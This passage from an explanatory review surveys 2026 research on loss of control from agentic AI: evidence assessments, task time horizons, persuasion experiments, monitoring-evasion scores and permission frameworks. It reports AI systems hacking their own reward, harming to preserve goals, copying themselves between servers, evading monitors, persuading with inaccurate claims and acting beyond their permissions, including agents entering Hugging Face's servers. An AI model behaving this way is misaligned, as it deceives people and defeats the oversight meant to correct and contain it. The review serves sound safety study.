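*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines how strong the evidence is that AI has such abilities. It considers only loss of control in which the AI seeks power. The paper draws on published threat models to identify eight properties that would contribute to this, and selects 19 studies from 2024 and 2025 that tested for at least one of them.

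Three of the authors independently judged each study on three points:

- **Construct validity:** whether the test measures the property itself. A model that recognises a well-known test question may simply have memorised it, which is different from understanding its own situation.
- **Content validity:** whether the test covers the whole property or only a corner of it.
- **External validity:** whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

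For each point they chose "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and a majority vote settled disagreements. A single "insufficient" made the study's finding speculative. A study with mostly "caution" marks counted as weak evidence, and one with mostly "reasonable" marks as strong evidence. The team then weighed the studies of each property against one another. Some studies covered several properties, so they appear more than once in these totals:

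| Property | Studies for | Studies against | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (a wrong goal that looked right in training) | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
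| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |

The evidence is broadest for deception, but most of the experiments pushed the model strongly towards it. The studies of agency mostly involved programming, so they provide little evidence about dangerous work. In one study of reward hacking, models trained on easily cheated tasks went on to rewrite their own reward less than 1% of the time, but further training didn't eliminate the behavior.

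The self-preservation tests put models in artificial crises where they could keep their goal only by doing harm. The persuasion studies used controlled conditions. In the only study of goal misgeneralisation, the models may have been behaving erratically rather than pursuing the wrong goal. RepliBench is evidence against models being able to replicate themselves, because they could do many of the steps but not the whole task. In the best-designed study of situational awareness, models failed the tests.

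Uuk and colleagues sum this up by calling loss of control "weakly plausible". They are describing the strength of the evidence, so the phrase doesn't mean that the probability is low. A danger could be very likely even if every study of it so far had serious flaws. The eight judgements can't be used to calculate a probability either, because nobody knows how the properties combine or whether an AI with all of them would escape control. It may also be impossible to gather better evidence responsibly, because the most realistic test would be to let an AI try to escape.

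The judgements depend a good deal on how strict the judges are. With stricter marking, only deception remains weakly plausible. With more generous marking, agency and deception become highly plausible, and the verdict on situational awareness reverses.

The paper's conclusion is less alarming than a reader might expect, given that three of its six authors work at the Future of Life Institute and that the team chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results.

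The assessment's bigger limitation is its age, because it covers only models released up to mid-2025. Anthropic has since found strong signs of test awareness in its newest models. Palisade's agents have copied themselves between servers, though only weakly defended ones. The Hugging Face attack happened on real systems, whereas none of the 19 studies scored well on external validity. The assessment also leaves out passive loss of control, so it has almost no bearing on gradual disempowerment.

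### How long a task can AI finish?

Most of the decisive pathways need an AI that can carry a plan through many steps. METR measures something close to this ability with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

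At that pace, AI would reach a time horizon of one month of full-time work (about 170 hours) around September 2027, and one year around October 2028. Sable's plan takes three years, but its copies can share the work. The July agents kept projects going for days by delegating parts of them, so a group of agents can pursue a plan longer than any one agent's time horizon.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Because the horizons are growing so fast, an error of that size would shift the dates above by only about four months.

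Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of task length aren't always equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. The steps look more even above half an hour, so this casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

A more basic objection, from the writer Ramez Naam, is that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside the companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if AI improved at real work as fast as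 it does on the benchmark, its performance on real work would lag by a year and a half. Naam thinks the lag is growing.

METR has also started testing tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

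METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up. These findings can be consistent with AI's weakness at other tasks if much of AI research is work that a computer can check, while people still choose what to work on. Taking over a country, by contrast, has no automatic check and offers few second attempts, so it resembles the tasks that AI does worst.

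### Persuasion, with and without an invitation

Two experiments from 2026 give much better evidence on persuasion than the studies that Uuk and colleagues had. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI or a person. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

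The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but the debaters still lost. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people who heard more of them were hardly more likely to feel lied to.

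AI also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did, after subtracting what people gave following an unrelated chat. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, though, the average shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Everyone in those experiments had agreed to a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether an AI could persuade people covertly. In the study, 3,160 people received a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot subtly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. This changed support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance, though a broader three-question scale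 showed a small effect. By comparison, one openly persuasive conversation changed support by 21 points.

The hidden campaign failed largely because basic income rarely came up in conversation. After five weeks, only a third of the group had been in a conversation that mentioned it, even though the researchers were paying them to chat at least ten times a week. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject.

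That is reassuring about an AI that tries to nudge a whole population through ordinary chats. It is less reassuring about the scenario in AI 2027, where officials give an AI the opportunity to persuade them by asking it about the decisions it wants to influence. The two experiments measured effects on opinions and donations, so they don't show whether an AI could talk an engineer into breaking a security rule.

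### Motive, skill and weak monitoring

A model can be highly capable and still stay under control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. It multiplies the three scores, so a model that scores near zero on one gets a low overall score however high the other two are.

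The researchers then ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted how often each one achieved a harmful aim without a monitor noticing. The combined scores correlated strongly with the results, at 0.84 where 1 is perfect. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini achieved harmful aims undetected more often because it was better at evading the monitor.

The match is less impressive than it looks because the researchers built the simulated cases from the same components as the scores, and the monitor was GPT-4.1, a much older model. But the comparison between GPT-5.2 and Gemini supports the idea that a list of dangerous skills alone is a poor guide to which model will cause trouble.

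### What people hand over

Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* goes further and largely sets the model's own abilities and motives aside. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers don't yet understand these well enough to rely on them, whereas people can already decide where to use an AI and what to let it do. They recommend looking at three things:

- **Deployment context:** what the AI is for and where it works. A mistake in a power station's control room can do far more harm than the same mistake in a travel app.
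- **Affordances:** the tools and resources within its reach, such as a connection to a payment system.
- **Permissions:** what it may do with them. It might be free to draft payments, for instance, but need a person to approve each one.

The Playbook also separates three degrees of loss of control by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. It costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government risk assessment. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The scenario Amodei forecasts, with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, would be a bounded loss of control if people eventually removed the botnet.

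Stix and colleagues found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. They used the same estimate for severity and for persistence, so a short disaster and a lasting one that cost the same look the same on their chart. They also left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain.

Stix and colleagues expect competition to push AI into more important roles with broader permissions until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", where AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They think society is very unlikely to avoid such a threat forever. They give no figures, but if, for example, the chance of a trigger stayed at 1% a year, the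 chance of at least one would pass 50% after 69 years.

The proposed remedy is to give the AI only the permissions each task requires, monitor it closely and prepare for emergencies. This works best against an AI that stays within its limits. The July agents had no permission to talk to one another or to enter Hugging Face's servers, but they did both. The Playbook also warns that a more advanced AI might manipulate people into granting it more permissions. Tight permissions still help in both cases, because people have more chances to notice an AI that has to break through its limits or persuade someone to loosen them.

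War is one reason people might loosen the limits. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) considers civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that aren't between great powers. An army under pressure may deploy an AI before anyone has tested it properly. A government that has lost many of its officials may let AI take over intelligence work and decisions. In the confusion of war, people may struggle to tell whether an AI is misbehaving, and switching it off could mean losing a battle.

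Such wars are common, with 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. But Kempkey and colleagues call this argument the most speculative part of their work and don't quantify it. It requires smaller countries or armed groups to have very capable AI. Armies also have a strong reason to prefer weapons that behave predictably, and AI might assist human officers without replacing them.

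### Where the chains can break

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne begin by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then consider what could prevent it. They find four possibilities:

1. Technical plateau: AI never becomes powerful enough.
2. Cultural plateau: people ban the research that would make it so.
3. Alignment: powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
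4. Perfect safety: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail. As an invented example, suppose each has a 50% chance of working if the ones before it have failed. The chance of destruction is then 50% × 50% × 50% × 50%, or about 6%. If each has only a 10% chance of working, the chance of destruction is about 66%. This calculation multiplies the probabilities that each protection fails, whereas Carlsmith's multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead to disaster. Pessimists and optimists who use it therefore have to say which protection they are counting on.

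The time-horizon trend shows little sign of a technical plateau so far. A cultural plateau would have stopped the AI 2027 scenario before Agent-4 existed. Alignment would stop both Sable and Agent-4, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AIs that do exactly what their operators ask could still disempower people. Perfect safety must hold for as long as dangerous systems exist. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff detected the problem several times without stopping it.

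Vredenburgh objects that these four stories suit decisive risks much better than accumulative ones. In the model, a technical plateau is enough to end the danger. But a plateau wouldn't remove accumulative risk, so people would still need to monitor and strengthen the systems that depend on AI. Vredenburgh also finds the philosophers' idea of an existential threat too narrow. It covers extinction and serious loss of autonomy, but leaves out a world in which AI takes so many resources that most human lives go very badly.

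Both sides think a serious accident is more likely than calm reflection to bring about a ban. Vredenburgh sees a moral problem with relying on an accident. A regulator who kept safety rules loose hoping for such an accident would be using the victims merely as a means to save everyone else. A regulator who kept them loose only to help the economy would avoid that charge, but humanity's survival would depend largely on luck. The accident would have to be bad enough to change people's minds without being the catastrophe itself. The Hugging Face attack alarmed many experts and led OpenAI to withdraw a model, but it has not led to a ban.
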